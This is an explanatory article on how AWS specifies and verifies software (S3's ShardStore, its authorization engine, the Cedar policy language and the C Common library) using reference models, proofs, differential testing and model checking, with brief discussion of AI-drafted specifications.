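The team checked overlapping operations with two model checkers that work directly on Rust code. Loom tries every order of steps but can handle only small pieces of code. Even a small test of the whole system has tens of thousands of steps, so the team wrote Shuttle, which tries orders at random. Loom found a bug in which one background task wrote a new chunk and, before it could record the chunk's location, another task deleted the chunk as unused. The team fixed this by making the first task lock that part of the disk until it had recorded the location.

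The models take up 450 lines, and the code that runs the checks takes up about 8,400. Together they are about a fifth of the size of ShardStore, which has 44,048 lines. Most of the specialists' code therefore compared ShardStore with its specification and steered the tests into awkward situations.

### Sixteen issues, two of them in the reference models

By the time of the 2021 paper, the checks had stopped 16 issues from reaching production. Most could have caused a node to lose data or store it incorrectly. S3 keeps copies on several nodes, so a crash that damaged the data on one node would not have lost a customer's data. Replacing the damaged copy, however, creates extra work for the rest of the system. The count excludes bugs that developers found on their own machines and fixed before submitting their code to the shared test system.

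Two of the 16 bugs were in the reference models, according to the paper's list, although Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* describes all 16 as bugs in the ShardStore code. In one, the model did not update correctly after a crash during clean-up. In the other, the model could give two chunks the same address, although other code relied on every address being unique.

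Running the models exposed both errors. The first random test that exposed the clean-up error had 61 operations, including nine crashes. The testing tool then automatically removed operations for as long as the test still failed, and ended with six operations and one crash. An engineer could work through a sequence that short by hand and see that the model was at fault. The specialists had also begun experimenting with proofs about the models themselves, for example that a stored item disappears only when someone deletes it.

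The paper also describes a bug that the checks should have caught but did not. An engineer had added a cache to one component, and every test made the cache so large that it never had to read from disk. A later change introduced a bug in the code that reads from disk, and a human reviewer spotted it. Once the team made the cache smaller, the tests found the bug too. The reference model had been correct, but the tests had never run the faulty code. The team now measures which code its tests run.

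Other parts of ShardStore had no complete specification in 2021, including the code that interprets S3's messages and some of the operations that manage the nodes. The team also did not test what happens when a disk fills up. Testing this would have required the model to predict how much space ShardStore should be using, which depends on details the team deliberately left out of the model.

### How much the storage engineers wrote

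Shortly before the paper appeared, AWS said one obstacle to proving S3 correct was that specifications are often large and complex and need experts to write them. Formal-methods experts also started the work on ShardStore's models and checks. Two worked full-time for nine months and a third joined them for three, a total of 21 person-months.

The storage engineers, who had no experience with formal methods, then took over most of the work. The paper reports that non-experts were the last to edit 18% of the lines, or roughly 1,500. Three engineers had each written more than 100 lines of new checks. Four had written new tests for overlapping operations, and reviewers had begun to ask for such tests whenever someone added code with overlapping operations.

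Amazon Science's statement that developers had written 18% of the "specifications" is misleading, because the reference models are only about 5% of the code counted and the rest is checking code. The figure is therefore very little evidence of who wrote the models. Bornholt and colleagues report separately, without giving a number, that experts wrote the first version of the models and the engineering team has made almost all the updates since. They also admit that the 18% figure is crude, since an engineer who renames a variable counts as the last editor of that line.

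In slides for a later talk, Bornholt and colleagues say that non-experts had written 20% of the model code, so their share had hardly changed. They also say that a third of the engineers had written models or checks of their own. The engineers contributed mainly by keeping the specifications up to date as the product changed every week. The experts had regarded this as essential, and would have considered the project a failure if each change to ShardStore had required their help.

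Early results helped persuade the engineers. The experts delivered the models one component at a time, and after the first exposed real bugs, engineers asked for the tests to block any release that failed them. Some started modeling their own components without waiting for the experts.

### Who checks an AI-drafted model

In 2025 Brooker and Desai expected AI assistants to start helping developers with formal models soon. The P project now offers PeasyAI, a tool for this. According to P's documentation, the user supplies a design document in plain English, and an AI model drafts the state machines, the specification and a test. The documentation recommends that the user review each file before saving it. The compiler and the P checker then run on the result. If they report an error, PeasyAI tries up to three times to fix it before asking the user for guidance.

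The user still has to judge whether the drafts match the design document, and automatic repair makes this harder. A check may fail because the AI model made a mistake or because the design is wrong, which is what the engineer wanted to find out. If PeasyAI changes the machines until they pass, they may no longer describe the system the team is going to build, and a user who accepts the repair without reading it could miss the design flaw. The documentation describes how people should use the tool and is not evidence of how AWS engineers use it.

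AWS has gone further with Project C2, which it announced on 30 November 2026. Brooker (2026), in *Project C2*, says it combines AI models with automated reasoning, and that AWS used it to find over 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects. AWS is also applying it to Aurora, DynamoDB and EBS, and customers can use it without knowing anything about automated reasoning. Wheatley (2026) describes how it works in *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools*. The system reads the code and its documentation to work out what the software is meant to do, then tries to prove that the code does it. Where the proof fails, it writes an ordinary test to confirm the bug is real and suggests a fix to the developers.

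The AI system supplies the statement of what the code should do. The test confirms how the software behaves, but whether that behaviour is a bug depends on what its owners intended. A developer who reads the test can correct a wrong guess about their intent. If the statement requires too little of the code and the proof succeeds, the developer has no failing test to read.

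## The AWS authorization engine: a specification recovered from old Java code

Project C2 uses AI models to work out what existing software is meant to do. A few years earlier, specialists at AWS did this by hand for the company's authorization engine, which decides whether to allow each request to AWS. The engine handles about a billion requests a second for more than 200 services.

The engine applies rules, called policies, that AWS customers write. Each policy is a list of statements, and each statement allows or denies certain users certain actions on certain data, sometimes under a condition. In an example from *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025), a user called eve may read and write files in her own folder if the file names match the pattern `photo-*.jpg`. When a request arrives, the engine finds the statements that match it. It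 allows the request if at least one of them allows it and none denies it, and otherwise refuses it.

### Why AWS wanted the same engine again

The old engine was a Java program that had been running for about a decade. Every change to it went through tests, several rounds of code review, a check by a central security team and attempts by outside testers to break in. Even so, the engineers found it increasingly hard to convince themselves that a complex change was safe. A mistake could show a customer's data to strangers or lock customers out of their own systems.

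McLaughlin (2022), in *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization*, gives the example of adding "or" to the policy language. Customers could write shorter policies, but the change might break their existing ones. The language guide was 111 pages long, and a single request could involve dozens of policies and dozens of variables, so nobody could test every case.

In 2019 AWS decided that it needed more assurance. The team planned to write a formal specification of what the engine already did, build a new engine and prove that it met the specification. Developers could then make the new engine faster and prove that it still met the same specification. Before adding a feature, they could prove that the new specification treated existing policies as before.

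The team considered proving the old Java code correct, but its error handling and in-place changes to data were difficult for the tools of the time. They chose instead to write the new engine in Dafny and translate it into Java.

The new engine had to reach the same decisions as the old one, because customers had built their systems around those decisions. Rungta (2024), in *Trillions of Formally Verified Authorizations a day!*, called it "absolutely critical" that the change did not affect users. The engineers who modelled DynamoDB and S3 could decide what their systems ought to do, but those working on the new engine had to match the old one's behaviour, so an unnoticed bug in it would become a requirement. Chakarov and colleagues do not list any bugs in the old engine.

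### Two months of reading and writing, three of testing

The team read the Java code and AWS's internal and public documentation. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025) later built a separate model of how the engine combines different kinds of policy, described in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*. They found the code too low-level to translate directly, because programmers had written it for speed, and the documentation too high-level to correspond closely to the code.

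Barnett and colleagues also tested the documentation by writing a program that followed it as literally as possible. They compared this program, the engine and their model on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests. The model agreed with the engine every time, but the program based on the documentation missed two edge cases. A specification written from the documentation alone would probably have missed them too. AWS has since improved the documentation.

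Asking colleagues would not always have helped either. Byron Cook, who founded AWS's automated reasoning group, says in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026) that groups of people find it hard to agree on rules and how to interpret them, and gives the details of AWS's policy language as an example from inside Amazon. The authorization team could at least settle such disagreements by checking what the running engine did.

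To use it that way, they needed a specification that could also run. In early 2020 Dafny had no compiler to Java, and the old engine's tests were in Java, so the team wrote a temporary version in Scala, which works easily with Java programs. It took about two months and came to 1,100 lines. Like the models at S3, it was a reference model, but here any disagreement with the old engine meant the model was wrong.

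The team first ran the old engine's existing tests on the Scala model, then turned to random tests. A random request almost never matches a random policy, so the engine and the model would have refused nearly every request without running most of their code. So the team wrote generators by hand to produce policies and requests likely to match, with realistic service names and internet addresses.

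After about three person-months of this work, the tests covered 83% of instructions and 72% of branches (the points where a program can go one way or another). They had exposed 13 differences between the specification and the old engine, or about one error for every 85 lines of a specification that experts had written while consulting the code. Chakarov and colleagues found this early testing extremely valuable, because proofs and tests on production data did not help them correct the specification until much later.

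They say that if they were starting today, they would skip Scala and write the specification directly in Dafny.

### Matching `p*g` against `png`

Once the Dafny tools were ready, the team moved the specification from Scala to Dafny and tested it again the same way. They also filled in details that the Scala version had left to other software. For example, the Scala version had passed patterns such as `photo-*.jpg` to a standard text-matching library. A prover can't analyze that library, so the Dafny specification had to include its own definition of matching.

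In these patterns, `*` stands for any run of characters, including none, and `?` stands for exactly one. The specification compares a pattern with a text using five rules:

1. If both are empty, they match.
2. If only the pattern is empty, they don't match.
3. If only the text is empty, they match only if the rest of the pattern consists of stars.
4. If the pattern begins with a star, try two options: remove the star, or keep it and remove the first character of the text. They match if either option leads to a match.
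5. Otherwise, the first characters must be the same, or the pattern must begin with `?`. Remove the first character from each and continue.

With the pattern `p*g` and the text `png`, the rules work like this:

| Pattern left | Text left | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| `p*g` | `png` | Both begin with `p`, so remove it from each |
| `*g` | `ng` | The pattern begins with a star, so first try removing the star |
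| `g` | `ng` | `g` and `n` differ, so this option fails |
| `*g` | `ng` | Go back and try the other option, removing `n` from the text |
| `*g` | `g` | Try removing the star |
| `g` | `g` | Both begin with `g`, so remove it from each |
| empty | empty | They match |

A reader can check these rules one at a time, but a program that followed them literally could be extremely slow. Each star creates a choice, and in the worst case the number of combinations grows exponentially. The production version uses a faster method, whose running time grows only with the square of the input's length. It takes 220 lines of Dafny, 111 of which exist only to help the prover and are left out of the compiled Java. The prover verified that the production version gives the same answer as the five rules for every pattern and text.

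### 52 lemmas and 11,570 lines

The team proved 52 lemmas (statements that each need their own proof) about the specification. One establishes the documented rule that a request is denied if a matching statement in any policy denies it, whatever the other statements allow. Another establishes that two stars in a row at the start of a pattern have the same effect as one, and Dafny proved this lemma without help.

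Proving lemmas like these checks the specification against what customers have read and what experts expect, so a failed proof would have been a warning. But each lemma covers only one aspect of the engine's behaviour, and proving it cannot show that the old engine behaves the same way, because the lemma is only about the specification.

The new engine has roughly one fast method for each function in the specification. Each method's contract requires the method to return the same result as the corresponding function on all inputs. The specification was used as a reference model in the tests and as the source of the contracts in the proofs.

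| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Specification and proofs (Dafny) | 11,570 |
| Assumptions about Java's libraries (Dafny) | 1,557 |
| Implementation (Dafny) | 2,751 |
| Implementation after translation (Java) | 3,303 |

Chakarov and colleagues do not count lines of specification and proof separately. The Scala model had only 1,100 lines, so most of the 11,570 lines are probably proof.

The library assumptions are also a kind of specification. The new engine uses Java's standard lists and strings, which Dafny cannot examine, so the team wrote down what each operation does, and the proofs relied on those descriptions without checking them. One assumption is that adding the contents of one list to another puts them at the end. If an assumption like that were wrong, a proof could succeed for code that does not work.

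The proofs were hard to maintain. As the project grew, most changes to the code or the tools broke at least one proof, even when the proof was unrelated to the change, and repairs delayed deployments by up to 14 days. At the worst point, the team's checks flagged 41 proof conditions as fragile. The team reduced that number to four by rewriting the most fragile proofs to rely less on automation.

### Java that the old engine's operators could read

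The engineers who ran the old engine were not Dafny experts, but they would have to trust the new one, maintain it and fix it in an emergency. McLaughlin's team insisted from the start that anyone who knew Java should be able to review the code.

Dafny's standard Java compiler produced code that was hard to read. Where a programmer would check whether the length of a pattern was zero, the generated code converted the length to an arbitrary-precision integer and then checked that integer's sign. The compiler also added variables with names like `_rhs0`. The team wrote its own compiler, which accepts only the parts of Dafny that have a close equivalent in Java and translates them almost line by line, so the result looks like code a person wrote.

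Amazon's engineers then reviewed the Java code as they would any other. McLaughlin says this was a way to earn developers' trust. He adds in his slides that engineers could change the Java directly in an emergency, though the proof would not cover the change until someone also made it in Dafny.

The team tested the new compiler rather than proving it correct. They generated random programs and compared its output with that of Dafny's standard compilers, which uncovered several bugs. The translation was also readable, which gave some protection because a reviewer could compare the Java with the Dafny.

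Reviewers who read only the Java could judge whether the code looked right, and the operators knew best how the engine was supposed to behave. But Chakarov and colleagues report no errors in the specification found by reviewers, so it is hard to say how much this review contributed beyond trust.

### Shadow testing in 2023

Throughout 2023, AWS ran the new engine alongside the old one on live requests. AWS used only the old engine's answers, so a wrong answer from the new one could not affect a customer. This method, called shadow testing, removes a weakness of the earlier random tests, which relied on guesses about what customers' policies and requests looked like.

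The team first compared the engines on a 0.1% sample of the requests and raised the share to 100% as disagreements became rarer. They deployed eight versions of the new engine this way. The comparisons exposed seven mismatches, and the team traced all of them to errors or gaps in the specification. They found no faults in the proofs or the tools.

Some of the mismatches involved unusual cases of wildcard matching and the way programs represent text. Chakarov and colleagues give no details, but even the simple rule for `?` can cause trouble, because Java stores most emoji as two units. Whoever writes the specification has to know whether `?` matches a whole emoji or half of one.

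The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests. This is overwhelming evidence that the two engines agree on common kinds of request, but weaker evidence for rare ones, because AWS receives that many requests in about twelve days at a billion a second. However, earlier versions had been tested on real requests throughout the year.

AWS switched to the new engine in early 2024 and kept the old one running in the background for another month. AWS found no differences and turned the old engine off. Cook says in AWS's *An unexpected discovery* that "no one noticed" the switch.

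Shadow testing also showed the team where the new engine was slow on real workloads. They could then optimise it, prove that the faster version met the specification and try it in the next round. None of these optimisations caused a wrong answer. Chakarov and colleagues report that the time per decision fell by 65% on average, which makes the new engine almost three times as fast. (Cook's post gives a lower figure, 50% faster.)

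### The missing milliseconds

One of the seven errors was a deliberate choice. Policies can include conditions on dates and times, so a customer can give a contractor access until noon. The engine compares the time of each request with the time in the policy.

The team decided that the new engine would ignore milliseconds, which made the specification and the proofs simpler. Millisecond precision seemed unnecessary because a new policy can take seconds to reach all of AWS's computers around the world. But the old engine used milliseconds, and shadow testing found real requests for which the two engines gave different results.

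Chakarov and colleagues do not describe those requests, but a disagreement could arise as follows. Suppose a policy allows access at or before 12:00:00, and a request arrives 400 milliseconds after noon. The old engine compares 12:00:00.400 with 12:00:00.000 and refuses the request. An engine that drops the milliseconds treats the two times as equal and allows it.

Dropping the milliseconds can also make the new engine refuse a request that the old one accepts. If a policy allows access only before 12:00:00.500, the old engine accepts a request that arrives at 12:00:00.300. Without milliseconds, both times become 12:00:00, so the request is no longer before the limit and the new engine refuses it.

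The team's argument was about how quickly a new policy takes effect. It doesn't apply when a policy has been in place for months and a request arrives in the same second as the policy's time limit. Most customers probably wouldn't have minded a difference of less than a second, but the aim was to reproduce the old engine's decisions, whether or not its precision was useful.

The proofs could not reveal the mistake because the specification and the implementation both left out milliseconds, so the implementation met the specification. Random tests were also unlikely to find it because two randomly chosen times rarely fall within the same second, though times that close do occur at a billion requests a second.

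Newcombe and his colleagues had described deciding what to leave out of a model as a special skill. Cook said something similar in an interview with Software Engineering Daily (2026): people who specify systems have to be "tasteful" about what they choose not to prove. The authorization team was experienced and had thought about this omission, but they were still wrong. They discovered the mistake because they had the old engine to compare with.

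### Thirty-eight authors

Chakarov and colleagues attribute a third of the four years of work to specification, proofs and implementation, a third to the compiler, and a third to testing and validation. Writing the specification therefore took less than a third of the effort, although much of the testing also checked whether the specification was right. They do not give a total in person-years, so the effort is hard to compare with the 21 person-months that specialists spent at S3.

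The paper has 38 authors. Thirty listed Amazon as their employer, including Rustan Leino, who created Dafny. The other eight, seven at universities and one at Meta, did their part of the work while at Amazon. Few companies could assemble such a team, which changed part of Dafny and built a compiler as well as using existing tools.

The author list does not show who wrote the specification or whether any of the authors had worked on the old engine. It does suggest that the work was divided differently than at S3, where specialists wrote the first models in the storage engineers' own programming language and then handed them over. The authorization specialists kept the specification in Dafny and gave the operators readable Java.

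Cook told Software Engineering Daily that perhaps 3,000 people in the world specialise in this kind of reasoning, and that very few people can state precisely in a formal language what a system must do. He also said that logicians and typical Amazon employees differ culturally, which makes it hard to find managers who understand both. These are one person's impressions, but he had spent more than ten years hiring for such teams.

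Amazon has tried to train more people. Dafny (2023), an article on teaching program verification at Amazon, describes a course for scientists and engineers. Dafny's automation makes the first exercises seem easy, but when it fails, learners may have no clear way to work out which hint the prover needs. The course teaches them to write out a proof in small formal steps, so that they always have something to try next. The evidence that it works is anecdotal, and the course mainly addresses proofs, so it would not teach someone how the old engine behaved, such as the fact that it kept milliseconds.

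Brooker and Desai think proof can be worth a large investment for security boundaries such as authorization. For most software, a company would struggle to justify four years of work on a replacement that behaves exactly like the original. AWS expected later changes to justify the work. Chakarov and colleagues say the team has already made some of these changes quickly and with confidence, but do not say how many or how long the changes took.

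AI agents now make some of the changes to AWS's software. Cook told All Things Distributed that AWS can run its existing proof tools on those changes, including any to the engine that interprets policies. If an agent rewrites the wildcard code to make it faster, the prover can check the new version against the same five rules. The team has already compared those rules with the old engine on a vast number of real requests.

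The specification of a new feature is harder to check. If AWS adds "or" to the policy language, an engineer can prove that existing policies keep their meaning. But shadow testing against the old engine cannot show whether "or" is specified correctly, because the old engine never had it.

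## Cedar: a policy language specified by its own designers

AWS designed Cedar as a new language in which developers write the access rules for their own applications. The team that designed it also wrote its formal specification. Cedar didn't have to match an older engine, so when the specification and the code disagreed, the team could decide which was right or change the language.

### One permit policy and one forbid policy

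Hietala (2023), in *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language*, gives the example of a photo-sharing site. This is a simplified version of her two policies:

```
permit (
  principal in Group::"janes-friends",
  action == Action::"view",
  resource in Album::"janes-trips"
);

forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { resource.private && resource.owner != principal };
```

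The permit policy lets Jane's friends view the photos in her trips album. The forbid policy stops people from doing anything with a private photo that belongs to someone else.

Suppose Alice, one of Jane's friends, asks to view flower.jpg, a non-private photo in the album. Cedar substitutes the details of her request for `principal`, `action` and `resource` in each policy. Alice is in the group, she wants to view the photo and the photo is in the album, so her request satisfies the permit policy. The photo isn't private, so the request doesn't satisfy the forbid policy, and Cedar allows it.

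If Alice asks for receipt.jpg, a private photo in the same album, her request satisfies both policies. Cedar denies it because a single forbid policy overrides any number of permit policies. Carol, who isn't in the group, can't see either photo. Her request for flower.jpg satisfies neither policy, and Cedar denies any request that doesn't satisfy a permit policy.

A policy can also cause an error while Cedar is evaluating it, and Cedar then ignores that policy. The forbid policy, for example, causes an error if a photo has no `private` attribute. Ignoring a permit policy only makes the site stricter, but ignoring a forbid policy can show a photo to the wrong people. Cedar therefore has a validator, which checks policies against a schema (the developer's description of the application's data) before anyone uses them. According to Cedar's documentation, the developer is responsible for making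 the schema correct, and the Cedar team is responsible for making the validator correct.

### A specification that runs

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's method, called verification-guided development. The team writes a reference model of each main component in Lean and proves properties of it. The production code is a separate program in Rust, with the optimisations and error messages that users need. Differential testing then compares the two on millions of random combinations of policies, data and requests.

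The component that makes the final decision is the authorizer. In words, its specification is:

1. List the forbid policies that the request satisfies.
2. List the permit policies that the request satisfies.
3. If there are no forbid policies on the first list and at least one permit policy on the second, allow the request.
4. Otherwise, refuse it.

The Lean version is about ten lines long and follows the same steps. Its two lists are named `forbids` and `permits`, and the decision is an ordinary if-then-else. Someone who knows how Cedar should behave can check it without knowing how to write proofs. But it relies on a separate evaluator to determine whether a request satisfies a policy, and the evaluator takes much longer to read.

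Even a specification this short can be wrong. Amazon Science's *How we built Cedar with automated reasoning and differential testing* gives a deliberately faulty version, which refuses a request if any forbid policy applies and allows it otherwise. This version correctly gives forbid policies priority, but it would let Carol see flower.jpg because no forbid policy applies to her. The mistake shows up when someone tries to prove that every allowed request satisfies a permit policy, because the prover can't complete the proof.

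Disselkoen and colleagues proved these properties of the real model:

- Cedar refuses every request that satisfies a forbid policy.
- Cedar refuses every request that satisfies no permit policy.
- Every request that Cedar allows satisfies at least one permit policy (the previous rule, put the other way round).
- The order of the policies makes no difference, and neither do duplicates.
- To save time, Cedar can skip policies that could not apply to a request, and this never changes the decision.
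- If the validator accepts a policy, evaluating the policy never causes a type error, such as an attempt to read an attribute that doesn't exist. (The request and the data have to fit the schema.)
- Every function in the model eventually finishes.

The rule that forbid policies take priority follows almost directly from the definition of the authorizer, and its proof has three steps. The proof about the validator was far harder. It took 18 person-days, according to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, and accounts for most of the proof code.

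| Component | Lean model (lines) | Lean proofs (lines) | Production Rust (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | none |
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser | none | none | 4,114 |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

The model is about 11% of the size of the Rust code, or 14% if the parser is excluded. The parser turns the text of a policy into a form the evaluator can use. The team did not model it, partly because it was unclear what they could usefully prove about it.

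### Bugs in the language and bugs in the code

The team found four bugs while writing proofs, all in the validator. One made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Lean normally requires a proof that a function finishes, and the team found the bug while writing that proof. Random testing missed it because the inputs that trigger it are rare. Hietala had listed a bug like this in 2023, when the model was still in Dafny, so the team may have found it before moving to Lean. The team found the other three while proving that policies the validator accepts cause no type errors.

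These were bugs in the design, so a programmer who followed it exactly would have reproduced them in Rust. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) add in *Cedar* that writing the specification exposed subtle bugs in the meaning of the language before any proof. They don't say how many.

Random testing found another 21 bugs:

| What the tests checked | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| The Rust and Lean authorizers give the same answer | 6 |
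| The Rust and Lean validators give the same answer | 4 |
| A policy stays the same when Cedar writes it out as text and reads it back | 6 |
| A policy also stays the same after automatic formatting | 2 |
| Policies that the validator accepts cause no type errors | 3 |
| The parser copes with arbitrary input | 0 |

Comparing the Rust code with the Lean model revealed only ten of these bugs. The other eleven were found by testing the Rust code alone, where the only specification was a simple property such as "reading back a policy gives the same policy".

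The model was not always right when the two versions disagreed. The team's list attributes two of the ten disagreements to the Rust code and one to the model, which rejected `::`, a valid internet address. For the other seven, the list records only that the two versions differed. For example, a function was called `lt` in one and `lessThan` in the other. The abstract of Hietala's talk describes the model as the "ground truth", but also says that the team sometimes used the Rust code as the specification, to check a new model before trying to prove anything about it.

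One disagreement led the team to change the language. An early version of Cedar could report the length of a string, but the model and the Rust code measured length differently. For example, an "é" typed as an "e" followed by a separate accent looks like one character to a reader, but it is two Unicode code points and takes three bytes in the usual encoding. The team decided that the feature would confuse more people than it helped, and dropped it. The engineers who rebuilt AWS's older authorization engine could not have removed a feature this way, because customers already relied on the engine's behaviour.

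Another design flaw was outside the model. Names in Cedar can have several parts, separated by `::`. According to Cedar's published design proposals, functions that read these names also accepted spaces and comments around the `::`, which many members of the team did not know. One application tried to block a certain kind of name by searching for `::Action`, but an extra space was enough to get past the check. The team noticed the problem only because of a typo in a demonstration, and changed the functions in June 2023.

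The published bug counts differ. *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* (Shah, poster, January 2024) lists 25 bugs from random testing and four from failed proofs. Disselkoen and colleagues report 21 from testing, which is the better figure because they describe each bug individually. Since 21 and four make 25, the poster probably gives the total in place of the number from testing, though neither source explains the difference. *Cedar* (Torlak, slides, November 2024) lists 26 from testing and six from proofs, so the team was still finding bugs.

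### Researchers on the development team

*How We Built Cedar* has 13 authors, most of them at AWS. Several had a research background. Mike Hicks was also at the University of Maryland, where Kesha Hietala had completed a doctorate on verifying software for quantum computers, and Emina Torlak was an affiliate professor at the University of Washington. The paper does not say who wrote which parts, or how many authors were software engineers rather than scientists. In *Cedar*, a talk abstract, Hicks says that the core development team proves the properties itself.

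At S3, specialists had to hand their models over to the storage engineers. The Cedar team needed no handover because it already included people who could write proofs. Cedar is therefore good evidence that designers can specify their own language, but weaker evidence that ordinary engineers can.

### From Dafny to Lean

The Cedar team wrote its first model in Dafny, whose automatic solver proved the authorizer's basic properties with little help. The proof about the validator was harder to automate, and a small change to the model or a minor update to Dafny or its solver could make the prover run out of time. AWS's authorization engineers had similar trouble with their Dafny proofs and rewrote the most fragile ones, but the Cedar team switched to another language.

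Bhakti Shah of the University of Chicago did an early port to Lean while working at AWS, with Torlak as advisor, and presented it in the student competition at POPL. Shah's first abstract describes both components as specified but only the authorizer's properties as proved. In October, Cedar (2023) published a proposal to switch to Lean while the model was still small and before the team began more proofs of this kind. The team accepted the proposal within two weeks and retired the Dafny version in March 2024.

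Shah's poster compares the two versions:

| | Dafny | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 2,896 lines | 1,729 lines |
| Proofs | 3,504 lines | 5,717 lines |
| Time to check the proofs | 519 seconds | 185 seconds |
| Time for the model to answer one test | about 3,400 microseconds | 4 to 5 microseconds |

(The proof totals are the sums of the poster's rows, because its printed total repeats the figures for the model.)

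The proofs grew because Dafny's solver fills in many steps that a person has to write out in Lean. The model shrank partly because of Lean and partly because the team simplified the validator's rules during the port. The greatest gain was in testing, because the Lean model answered each test about 700 times as fast as the Dafny model, which ran as translated Java code. That left time for many more tests each night.

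AWS warns that Lean has a steep learning curve, because newcomers have to learn its tactics, the commands that carry out steps of a proof, and when to use each one. AWS advises people to keep their first models and proofs simple, and to be ready to restructure code that would be acceptable in another language. The Cedar team, for example, had to write its own sets and maps because the standard ones couldn't be used inside the Lean definition of a Cedar value. AWS also says that documentation is sparse, but that writing proofs becomes much like programming with practice. Lean's own website calls the approach accessible to software engineers, but gives no evidence from engineers who tried it.

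### How the team specifies new features

A new feature begins as a proposal that explains in ordinary English, with examples, what the feature should do. The proposal for the `is` operator, which checks what type of thing a name refers to, stated that `User::"alice" is User` should be true and `Namespace::User::"alice" is User` should be false. The proposal also listed the work that would follow, including updates to the formal model, the proofs and the random tests.

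AWS does not release a new version of Cedar until all three are up to date. The proposal doesn't assign the updates to a particular person or a separate group of specialists. In practice, developers submit them as changes to the shared specification, as four did for three later features.

Those features also required changes to SymCert, a newer part of the specification. Cedar comes with tools that check how policies behave on every possible request. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, one policy lets all users create to-do lists and see the lists they own, while another forbids interns to create lists. If a developer replaces both with a single permit policy that excludes interns, the tool finds a request on which the old and new policies differ, because interns can no longer see their own lists.

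To find such a request, the tool translates the policies into a logical formula and passes it to an automatic solver. A mistake in the translation could make the tool report that two sets of policies are equivalent when they are not. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes a version of the translation written in Lean, with a proof that it preserves the meaning of every policy. Torlak also proved that, if the solver is correct, every counterexample the tool reports is genuine.

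The models are 2,239 lines long and took 158 hours to write, and the proofs are 21,747 lines long and took 505 hours. Most of this work was reusable, so specifying five analyses for an AWS service later took less than an hour, and proving them correct took another seven hours. The service is written in Rust, and engineers test it every day against the Lean version.

Torlak also reports what it took to add the three later features. The line counts include proofs.

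| New feature | Core specification | SymCert |
|---|---|---|
| Types with a fixed list of members | 107 lines, 3 days | 22 lines, a few minutes |
| Dates and durations | 950 lines, 26 days | 2,537 lines, 8 days |
| Tags | 367 lines, 1 day | 1,261 lines, 4 days |

Some of the times are estimates based on when developers submitted code. The dates and durations feature took longest, partly because the written proposal was ambiguous and the developers had to settle what it meant before they could formalise it. A developer who was new to Lean then added the feature to SymCert in eight days. This is the best evidence for AWS's claim that programmers can learn Lean, but it concerns only one person, who had existing proofs to follow and whose background Torlak doesn't describe.

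### Testing in place of a proof

The proofs are about the Lean model, but applications run the Rust code, and testing can miss differences between the two. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that random testing missed. In one, the Rust code incorrectly implemented `in`, the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group, which is central to access control. The tests had never generated an input that revealed the bug, but the team fixed it before making Cedar open source.

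Two of the other missed bugs also needed very unusual inputs. The remaining six were in places the tests did not reach, such as the handling of malformed policies. Running every line of code was not enough either. In a typical run of one test, more than a third of the policy conditions were just `true` or `false`, and the team learned little from them about how Cedar handled real conditions. The team wrote another generator to produce more varied conditions.

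The team had considered two ways of proving the production code correct. It could have written that code in Lean as well, proved that it matched the model and compiled it to C. But few developers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and an engineer dealing with a failure might have to trace it through generated C code. A bug in Lean's compiler could also create a security hole, because C does not protect against memory errors. The other option was to verify the Rust code directly. Disselkoen and colleagues thought the tools for this were not ready in 2024, because they couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library and sometimes struggled with larger programs. The team would probably also have had to write less natural Rust to suit the tools.

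These are good reasons for a language that is still gaining features. The engineers who rebuilt the older authorization engine did prove their production code correct, but the project took four years and they had to write their own compiler. Such a proof would also have missed many of Cedar's bugs. It would have exposed the error in `in`, but it would have missed the parser bugs, because the parser has no model, and the bug that made the validator run forever, because the model had the same bug.

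The objection is strongest for security. A random test is unlikely to hit a very rare input, but an attacker can read Cedar's public code and look for one. For the small part of Cedar that decides whether to allow a request, a proof about the Rust code would therefore be much more useful than another night of testing, if the tools were capable of it. Microsoft has since begun verifying Rust code in its cryptographic library.

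## Verified libraries at AWS and Microsoft: published standards, contracts and test harnesses

Cedar's team invented the language, so it could decide what every feature should do. Someone who specifies a library (code that other programs call) can often take part of the specification from existing sources. The C language has memory rules that apply to every C program, and standards bodies publish exact descriptions of encryption algorithms. But these sources omit much of what a proof requires, such as which inputs a function may receive and which parts of memory it may change.

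### A unit test for every input

AWS C Common is an open-source library of lists, buffers, hash tables and other basic parts that AWS's C software relies on. In 2019 one full-time verification engineer and two interns at AWS checked it for memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list. They specified and verified 171 functions in 24 weeks, according to *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* (Chong, Cook and colleagues, 2020). Those functions account for 98% of the calls that one of AWS's encryption libraries makes to AWS C Common.

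They used CBMC, a model checker that works on C code instead of a design model. CBMC turns a function into a logical formula that has a solution only if some input makes an assertion fail, and a solver then searches for a solution. The user limits how many times each loop can repeat, and CBMC checks that no loop needs to exceed its limit.

CBMC adds its own assertions for memory errors, so nobody had to write a rule against reading past the end of a list. The team mainly had to write a harness for each function. A harness is a small program that calls the function and specifies which inputs it may receive.

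One of the 171 functions fetches the item at a given position in a list. A unit test might create a list of three numbers and ask for the second. The harness is more general:

1. Create a list whose fields can have any values, up to a maximum size.
2. Let the position be any number.
3. Assume that the list is valid and that the caller has provided a place to put the result.
4. Call the function.
5. If the call succeeded, assert that the position was inside the list. Either way, assert that the list is still valid.

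The average harness has 20 lines of C, not counting comments, and a developer can read it like a test. But it is a weak specification of what the function is for. A faulty version of the function that checked the position and then always fetched the first item would pass, because the harness never compares the result with the item at that position.

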